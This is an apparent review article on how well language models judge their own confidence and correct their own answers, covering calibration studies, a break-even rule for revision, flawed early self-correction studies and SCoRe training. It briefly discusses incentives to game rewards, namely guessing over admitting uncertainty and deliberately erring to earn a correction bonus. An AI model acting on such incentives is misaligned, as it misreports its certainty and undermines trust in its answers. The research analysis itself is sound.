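An AUROC of 0.8 is less helpful for finding errors than it may sound. If a model's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones, AUROC determines what share of its errors it can catch for a given share of right answers flagged as false alarms. The table assumes that the model rechecks its least confident answers until it has rechecked one in five of the right ones.

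| AUROC | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 93% |

Opus 4.6 answered 95.1% of the questions correctly, so 1,000 answers would contain about 49 errors. If its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.8, the model would recheck about 31 of these errors along with 190 right answers. Six out of seven rechecks would therefore be of right answers, which the model might change to wrong ones. These figures are rough because they assume that confidence scores follow bell curves, and real scores don't. As models become more accurate, they have fewer errors to find, so a larger share of rechecks falls on right answers unless sensitivity also improves.

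Sensitivity can also rise without any improvement in a model's ability to doubt itself. Cacioli gave newer models the questions that their predecessors had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 82.6% of the questions Gemma 3 27B had missed, but it was about as confident as its predecessor in the errors that remained. Its AUROC was higher mainly because it made fewer confident mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered only 35% of the questions Opus 4.1 had missed, but its average confidence on the rest was 81.2%, down from Opus 4.1's 89.1%. This is a small improvement in monitoring, since Opus 4.5 was still highly confident in its wrong answers.

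The results also depend on how the tester asks. For 20 of the models, Cacioli had scores from another test, in which the model had to keep or withdraw each answer and place bets. A model's sensitivity on that test did not predict its sensitivity in the atlas (the rank correlation was 0.00). The two tests used different questions, so the format may not be the only reason.

### Does a model know its own strengths?

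A model's confidence could be informative because it reflects some knowledge of the model's own abilities, or because the model has learned which questions are generally hard. Moran and Whiting tried to separate these explanations by testing 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the models had to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer it.

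Moran and Whiting compared every pair of models to see whether the more confident one did better on questions where the two differed in confidence. The correlation (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) averaged 0.037 on the factual benchmark and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small effects disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy. A model's self-assessment predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

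The models largely agreed on which factual questions were easier or harder, but differed in how readily they predicted they could answer them. Their shared ranking was only a rough guide to real difficulty. Its correlation with the models' actual performance was 0.59 across all the factual questions. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong, and questions that nearly all predicted they could, or could not, answer.

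One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with a τ of 0.072 that persisted among equally accurate models. The effect came from pairs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering yes or no. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because they define metacognition as judging an ability without using it.

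That definition suits a company that wants to send each question to the model best able to answer it. It is too narrow for self-correction, where a model has already attempted the question and can work through it again. A general sense of difficulty can also be useful here, since it can help identify the answers that most need checking. A single yes or no is also a coarse measure that could hide small differences in self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small difference of this kind in 2022, when models trained to predict their own success did so more accurately than they predicted another model's.

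### Grading that rewards guessing

When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of one of the researchers who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), but only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The variation was a sign of uncertainty, yet the model never said that it did not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test and train models.

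Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

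They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect to gain 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if every major leaderboard still rewarded guessing.

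The argument explains why a model would guess even if it could accurately judge its own uncertainty. It less clearly explains why models give inflated figures when asked directly how confident they are. The argument is based on mathematical proofs and a survey of benchmarks. Training the same model under both grading rules and comparing the results would test it more directly.

There is some evidence that later training harms calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues also found worse calibration in models trained on human feedback, but a single adjustment to the spread of the probabilities made them fairly well calibrated again. This suggests that the training mostly distorted that spread, and that the probabilities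 kept much of their information about which answers were likely to be right.

### Training models to report confidence

If rewards for right answers alone encourage guessing, developers can also reward accurate confidence. One standard way is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

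penalty = (q − y)²

A model that is right with probability p minimises its average penalty by stating p as its confidence. If a guess has even odds of being right, stating 95% confidence gives an average penalty of about 0.45, while stating 50% gives 0.25.

Moran and Whiting cite several recent training methods that add a confidence term to the reward. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that using metacognitive accuracy as an extra reward consistently made a range of models better at expressing their internal uncertainty, as did a prompt telling the model that it had good metacognition. But a model can report its internal uncertainty faithfully and still misjudge how likely it is to be right if it is confident in something false.

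In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how accurately they would answer multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training set. Part of the gain may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence, since they asked the models for a number before training and used a probe afterwards.

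The trained models' confidence followed their actual accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less familiar topics it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. Consistency is often a good substitute for accuracy because a competent model usually favours the right answer, but it is misleading when the model strongly favours a wrong one.

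On arithmetic questions similar to its training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It chose the same wrong option almost every time on many medical questions, and its confidence was high on many of them. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options.

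Yax and colleagues compare the first signal to the judgment of an outside observer who has learned a model's record on certain topics, and the second to introspection. Introspection carries over to new topics, but it can't distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. The models they tested answered without written reasoning and were far smaller than the leading systems, so larger models may learn more.

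### Weak signal or weak use

Models act on their confidence to some extent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly, and computed the average difference. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

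*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, used a delegation game to test how well 17 models use the signal. Each model first saw how a simulated teammate performed on a set of questions. For each new question, it then chose whether to answer or hand over to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. A good player would keep the questions it was likely to get right and pass on the others.

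Ackerman compared each model's choices about which questions to keep with its answers to the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation between having been right and keeping the question was never above 0.3. This could be because the models had a poor signal of whether they were right, so Ackerman also compared their choices with the spread of their own token probabilities. That correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models thus used some of the information they had, but left much of it unused.

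Some of the failures had little to do with confidence. OpenAI's models nearly always kept more questions than they should have, GPT-5 without reasoning most of all. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better with the teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. The biases in delegation also weaken the case for treating bets and choices as a direct measure of confidence, since a model may keep a question even when it is unsure of its answer.

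Moran and Whiting found that the text models write while judging whether they can answer a question contains information that their verdicts don't use. They trained a simple classifier on surface features of this text, such as the frequency of "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success at least as well as the model's verdict did. On the legal benchmark, the AUROC was 0.788 for the classifier and 0.474 for Gemini Flash's verdicts, which were slightly worse than chance. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on examples that showed which attempts succeeded, while the model got no such feedback.

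The evidence suggests that models have imperfect signals of their own errors and also make poor use of them. Models often contain information about their likely errors that their stated confidence and choices do not reflect, and better training or a probe can recover some of it. But even the better signals miss many errors. Using them perfectly would not help when a model gives a wrong answer consistently and with no sign of uncertainty. Finding such an error requires outside information or, as with 7 × 24, another way to work out the answer.

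## Noticing and repairing an error without outside help

A model that reviews its own answer has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. In the example of 17 boxes with 24 pencils each, it has to detect that the total of 398 is wrong, trace the error to 7 × 24 = 158 and replace 158 with 168. A model can also solve the whole problem again without first detecting or locating an error.

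### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

Language models often correct a user's mistake but fail to correct the same mistake in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this gap in 14 open non-reasoning models by planting identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own response, which the model then continued. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions, faulty steps in school mathematics, and real mistakes from solutions written by language models. In one example, a model corrected a user who had said that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its own response without a correction when the same sentence was planted there.

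Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after errors in the user's text and 28% of the time after the same errors in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. This is a relative drop in accuracy, so it doesn't mean the models missed 64.5% of their own errors. A model that recovered from only 10% of errors, whether in the user's text or its own, would have a blind spot of zero. Closed models also had blind spots, with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

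Adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text without "Wait" and 79.3% with it, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. The word contains no information about how to solve the problem, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors but lacked a trigger for doing so.

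Part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop writing. The model always writes a new response when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop when the error is at the end of its own response. Adding "Wait" prevents it from stopping there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose text contains the error from the effect of where the error falls in the conversation.

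The effect is much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least that share, but the experiment cannot show whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or the trigger. A better trigger might therefore fix few of the mistakes that models make in ordinary use, even though it fixes most of the planted ones.

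Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several popular data sets for training ordinary chat models, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However", whereas in one set of text written by reasoning models, it contains 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of these examples came from outside mathematics, but the model still got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit. Reasoning models, which have seen many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

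Self-correction seems to be triggered in at least two ways. In two small models, Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own text and when it was in the user's. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for the user's text made the models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" also led to more corrections, but it barely moved the activations in that direction.

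Other work has found more correction in ordinary models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the reasoning that open models had written and let the models continue. Models from several families often recovered within the same response, sometimes without acknowledging the error, and even models without special training in long reasoning could recover. The difference may arise because a model interrupted partway through its reasoning still has more to write, and so more chances to recover.

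Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so the experiment could not show how the word affects correct work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examined when a model writes "Wait" on its own, before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, "Wait" followed 47.1% of passages with a planted error and 19.9% of passages without one. After training, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word became a better signal of errors, but the model also used it more often after correct text. If one passage in ten contained an error, about three-quarters of the trained model's "Waits" would follow error-free passages.

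### Finding the faulty step

Once a model doubts an answer, it helps to know where the mistake is. When Tyen and colleagues gave models the true location of a mistake and had them go back to that point, results improved on all five of their reasoning tasks. Giving the location also reveals that a mistake exists, so the gain reflects help with two of the three steps, noticing the error and locating it.

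A model working alone has to locate the error itself. Li asked three models to name the faulty step in their wrong solutions, then gave each model the step it had named as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li concludes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight of its 30 errors with hints and five without. These results are compatible with those of Tyen and colleagues, because a correct location saves the model work, while a wrong one may direct its attention to a step that was fine.

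Tao and colleagues gave models even less help, telling them only whether their answers to four-option multiple-choice questions were right or wrong. A program that ruled out its first choice and picked at random from the other three would repair a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) did a little better than this, GPT-4o (33.4%) matched it, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B did worse, repairing only about 17%.

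Knowing which answers were right helped these weaker models more. All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers when told those answers were right. Without being told, they had changed some right answers to wrong ones. Any account of self-correction therefore has to include the right answers that a review makes wrong.

### The break-even rule

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a review, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. The review keeps a share 1 − d of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones, so accuracy afterwards is

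a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy:

a′ − a = (1 − a)r − ad

The first term is what the review repairs and the second is what it spoils. The change is positive only if

r/d > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one. As Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, it rises quickly with accuracy, from 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time to 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error.

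The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when a model repairs 30% of its errors and spoils 4% of its right answers.

| Accuracy before review | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Net change | r/d needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 20 | +130 | 1 |
| 75% | 75 | 30 | +45 | 3 |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | −6 | 9 |
| 95% | 15 | 38 | −23 | 19 |

The model is equally good at reviewing in every row. For any fixed rates r and d, the review stops helping once accuracy passes r/(r + d), which is about 88% here.

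Real models show the same effect. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counted the answers that 29 open models repaired and spoiled on up to three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B on yes-or-no reading questions both repaired 35.0% of their errors. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, and the larger one spoiled 5.4%. The smaller model still gained 25.5 percentage points, because it started at 17.4% accuracy and had few right answers to lose. The larger model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points. To break even, it had to repair errors at 8.4 times the rate at which it spoiled right answers, but its ratio was 6.4.

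The rule also gives a baseline for judging whether a review involves real checking. Suppose a model ignores its first answer and solves each problem again with the same chance of success. It will correct some errors and replace some right answers with wrong ones, but its average accuracy will stay the same. A substantial repair rate is therefore weak evidence of self-correction unless r/d is also clearly above the break-even point.

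Revision is more likely to help if a model rechecks only the answers it doubts. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 951 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so reviewing all 1,000 would raise accuracy only if r were more than 19 times d. If the model rechecked only its least confident answers, it would review 31 errors and 190 right answers, and r would need to be only about 6 times d. Revision is therefore safer and takes less computation when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, although the answers it doubts may also be the hardest to repair.

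Zhang tested this idea with a small classifier that used features of the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% after revising all of them, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which to revise. But when Qwen3-Coder-30B judged whether causal claims followed from correlations, revising every answer raised its score from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the classifier prevented all of that improvement. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory because the records are not enough to confirm that all the test questions were separate from the training data. The classifier also learned from questions with known answers, which a model working alone would not have.

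The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Instructions that pressed the models to switch answers led them to fix more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones rose by more.

A score can also barely change after a review for different reasons. On the school mathematics problems, OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers before and after because it either chose to keep each answer or defaulted to keeping it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell only from 1,220 to 1,216, but it had repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31. Better selection might have preserved its useful corrections.

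### How early studies overstated the gains

Huang and colleagues found that in some early reports of success, researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Correct answers are then never revised, so the damage rate is zero and any repair raises accuracy. Under this procedure, even random guessing would look like self-correction on a multiple-choice test.

When Huang and colleagues removed the answer key, accuracy fell or stayed level for every model and benchmark they tested. GPT-3.5 had one of the largest drops, from 75.8% to 38.1% on everyday-knowledge questions after one review. The wrong options on these questions often seem relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model to switch to one of them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on school mathematics before review and between 88.0% and 91.0% after one review, depending on which of three review prompts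 it was given.

Reitich used the totals that Huang and colleagues had reported to work out how GPT-4's answers must have changed. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics problems right at first and 183 right after one review. It could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. With the answer key, its score rose to 195, so it repaired exactly four answers and spoiled none. The drop from 191 to 183 therefore proves that GPT-4 spoiled more answers than it repaired, but not that it was unable to repair errors.

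Huang and colleagues also found that earlier work compared methods unfairly, because the methods used different numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. This method scored 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But taking the most common answer among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Most of the benefit seemed to come from having more attempts, and the criticism added nothing.

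The other flaw was that, in a writing task with constraints, the review instructions described the task more fully than the first prompt did. Using the earlier study's prompts, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised scores from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

Kamoi and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They argued that many studies had tested self-correction under unrealistic conditions or with unfair comparisons, and that it worked mainly where reliable outside feedback was available. They saw detecting errors as the recurring obstacle. *CorrectBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares self-correction methods, found some gains on complex reasoning but little benefit for reasoning models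 such as DeepSeek-R1. Simply asking a model to think step by step remained competitive and used less computation.

Changes in answer format can also produce false gains. A model may solve a problem correctly but write its answer in a form the scoring software cannot read. If it then rewrites the answer in the expected form, the software counts this as a corrected error. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that such format changes explain most of the apparent effects of self-correction in small and medium-sized models, including some of the apparent harm.

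The scoring method can change results greatly. Zhang asked models either to keep their answer or to give a new one. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% on the mathematics problems when Zhang followed its decisions to keep or change each answer, but 0% when the software scored only the text of its second response. Llama 3.1 8B's 25.5-point gain also calls for some caution, because its starting score of 17.4% on school mathematics is so low that the first prompt or the answer format may have held the model back.

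Having a language model read text and judge which sentences are corrections is no more reliable than having a person do it. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, human experts labelled a sample of sentences and found that the share containing real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training. A language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it had counted many ordinary sentences from the untrained model as revisions.

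### Where checking is easier than solving

Even with these flaws removed, some tasks give a model an advantage on the second pass. Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT, a type of logic puzzle. The model receives a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false" and must choose a value for every variable so that all the clauses hold. Finding a solution can be very hard because the number of combinations doubles with each added variable, but checking one only requires reading through the list once.

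After a review with no answer key, test result or other outside information, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On average, the review removed about two-thirds of the models' errors.

The other benchmarks produced smaller gains and a few losses. Stav and colleagues report the shares of answers that each review repaired and spoiled, which is enough to apply the break-even rule. The table compares three cases in which the models started with almost the same accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard of difficult reasoning tasks. The figures for both benchmarks are for multiple-choice questions.

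| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mistral Large, SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review, a | 34.2% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Repair rate, r | 16.0% | 19.6% | 49.7% |
| Damage rate, d | 27.3% | 37.9% | 6.1% |
| r/d | 0.59 | 0.52 | 8.2 |
| r/d needed to break even | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Change in accuracy | +1.2 points | −0.5 points | +30.3 points |

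Gemini 2.5 Pro just cleared the threshold for a net gain, and Claude Haiku 4.5 just missed it. Gemini repaired 17 of its 161 answers and spoiled 15, so it gained only two correct answers overall. Both models' results are close to what a model would achieve by answering every question afresh. The threshold was also very low, because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. A model with Gemini's repair and damage rates but an initial accuracy of 80% would lose almost 19 percentage points of accuracy.

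Mistral Large had the same threshold to meet on SAT and exceeded it by a factor of 15. It repaired errors about three times as often as Gemini did on the exam questions, but the bigger difference was in the damage rate. A model that checks every clause of a correct SAT solution finds no violation and has no reason to change it. It can't check its answer to an exam question about an obscure fact this way, so it may change a right answer to a wrong one.

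Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They had two language models rate how easy each task's answers were to check and how much reasoning the task required. Average gains were larger on tasks rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks rated as requiring more reasoning (0.54). The biggest gain was 16.2 points, on logic puzzles with several interlocking clues, and the worst result was a loss of 4.3 points, on recommending films. The ratings may reflect the biases of the models that produced them.

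The gains on SAT may also have causes other than self-correction. Stav and colleagues did not compare them with the gains from a second independent attempt, or from a single attempt with twice as much computation. Their review prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, whereas the first prompt asked only for an assignment that satisfied them all. By Huang and colleagues' argument, some of the gain might disappear if the first prompt included the same advice. Still, it is hard to explain the very low damage rates by re-answering alone, since fresh attempts would have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

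Tao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds against intrinsic self-correction. They hold that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its earlier answer, because that answer contains no new information. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, four of their five main models did no better and no worse when reviewing their answer than when making a fresh attempt. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly worse when reviewing.

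The argument does not hold for every task. A SAT puzzle and 7 × 24 both contain everything needed to solve them. The model only has to compute the answer, and a proposed solution can make that computation easier. The argument is more convincing for facts, because a model that does not know the year of a treaty cannot learn it by reading its own guess.

People did better than the models in the same experiment. Tao and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same questions and the same chance to revise, and their average accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 83.0% to 88.0% after revision. On a second task, guessing a film's star rating from its review, the crowdworkers' average error fell, while all five models' errors grew. The crowdworkers changed fewer answers than the models did, but a larger share of their changes were improvements.

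Detection explains only part of this difference. On the mathematics questions, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly distinguish between them. On film ratings, they changed both at similar rates. Some of the harm came from the instructions, which asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the earlier answer. When the instructions instead asked for changes only where the model found a specific error, the models revised their ratings much less often, which reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

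### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to repair?

The break-even rule implies that revision is riskier for more accurate models even if their repair rate stays the same. Li argues that the repair rate also falls as models improve, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the harder problems from a school mathematics benchmark, the most accurate model had the lowest repair rate.

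| | Accuracy | Errors repaired | 95% confidence interval for the repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 6% to 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 22% to 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 20% to 34% |

Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, and a model can often fix these by redoing the calculation. Misreadings of the problem and errors of logic made up 77% of DeepSeek's errors. A model that misreads a problem will probably misread it again when it checks its answer.

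The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek's correction rate rests on 30 errors, and its confidence interval contains most of the other two models' intervals. The models classified their own errors, and Li did not check the labels against human judgement. Claude 3 Haiku also repaired slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, although calculation slips made up a much smaller share of them (37%), which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

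A selection effect could lead more accurate models to repair a smaller share of their errors, even if those errors are no deeper. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem will repair 60% of its errors just by trying again, while a model that always solves 94% of problems and never solves the other 6% will repair none. The more reliable a model is on the problems it can solve, the larger the share of its errors that come from problems it cannot solve at all.

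The results of Stav and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the task. On the open-ended questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, repaired only 9% of its errors, while the other four repaired between 14% and 24%, which fits the paradox. On SAT, the order was nearly reversed. Mistral Large, the least accurate model, repaired 50% of its errors, while Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate, repaired all of its few errors. Stronger models may also be better at repairing their errors when solutions are easy to check.

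Stronger models do not necessarily benefit from reviewing their own answers. Tao and colleagues ran their multiple-choice test on two newer models, and both scored slightly lower after review. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These losses are no larger than one would expect from models that mostly keep their answers or answer the questions again.

The most recent evidence is more favourable. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a computer engineering task. Each model had to choose the fastest of four designs for a system that runs language models, using a simulator with a planted flaw. In half of the problems, the flaw distorted the simulator's predictions, but the design it recommended was still the best. In the other half, the flaw made it recommend the wrong design. After choosing, the model was asked to review its choice and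 name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. Each model attempted 58 problems three times, making 174 choices.

| | Right at first | Wrong choices repaired | Right choices spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 of 21 | 1 of 153 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 of 37 | 1 of 137 | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 of 85 | 10 of 89 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 of 85 | 15 of 89 | 91 |

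GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate model at the start, so it needed the highest ratio of repair rate (r) to damage rate (d) to improve. It needed a ratio of about 7 and had one of about 100. Its repair rate was the highest in the table and its damage rate was the lowest, the opposite of what the paradox would predict. GPT-5.6 Terra made three more repairs than Astra but changed 15 right choices to wrong ones, so its number of right choices barely changed. Twelve of the 13 models ended with more right choices than they had at first.

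This was not a pure test of intrinsic self-correction, because the request for a review directed the models to flaws in the simulator, which the first request had not mentioned. The models could also open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the faulty part of the simulator's code before its first choice in only 4% of conversations, but had read it by the end of the review in 80%. Some of its repairs therefore came from reading the evidence for the first time.

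That explanation does not work for Astra, which had read the faulty code before its first choice every time. In all 14 of its repairs, Astra had noticed the flaw and rejected the simulator's sound recommendation, then worked out on review that the flaw did not change which design was best. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether a second independent attempt, or more computation on the first one, would have done as well.

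## Training models to correct themselves while they reason

Reviewing their answers lowered GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's accuracy on most tests but raised GPT-6 Astra's, and training may explain part of the difference. Ordinary chat models' training data contains few corrections, so an obvious remedy is to collect examples and train the model to imitate them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before turning to another method.

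### Why imitating corrections falls short

Kumar and colleagues had the model answer mathematics problems twice. Before the second answer, they told it that the first might contain an error, without revealing whether it did. They built one training set from cases in which the model corrected a wrong first answer, and another by pairing wrong answers with right ones. They also made a larger version of each set by adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

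The table converts their percentages into counts for the 500 test problems. The last row is their own method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| Successful corrections | 277 | 27 | 98 | 206 |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 268 | 13 | 11 | 270 |
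| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| SCoRe | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

Training on successful corrections made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones, probably because every example showed a model changing its answer. Adding examples in which the model kept a right answer prevented most of these errors, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. When the same kind of examples were added to the paired answers, the trained model never corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one when it reviewed its work.

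Kumar and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. First, the errors in the training examples came from the original model, not the model being trained. During training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Second, the model learned to change very little. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its first answer, while the models trained on examples often made no edits.

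Reinforcement learning deals with the first cause, because the model trains on answers it has just written, but it does not automatically deal with the second. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. A model can get that reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer, without learning to correct mistakes.

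### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe prevents this shortcut by training in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second answer and penalizes it if its first answers drift from the original model's. The first answers therefore stay about as error-prone as before, and the model can increase its reward only by improving on them.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

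bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

r₁ is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, r₂ is defined the same way for the second answer, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. The totals below use α = 2 for illustration.

| First answer | Second answer | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

If only these totals counted, a model would score highest by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. A milder penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this, and first-answer accuracy rose during training.

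After reviewing its answers to 500 problems, the model trained with SCoRe had 322 right, compared with 207 for the untrained model. It corrected only six more wrong answers than the untrained model but changed 72 fewer right answers to wrong ones, so the training mostly taught it to leave right answers alone. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to improve the first answer, the model got 309 problems right without a review. Learning to correct therefore added 13 right answers, but it required the model to write every solution twice.

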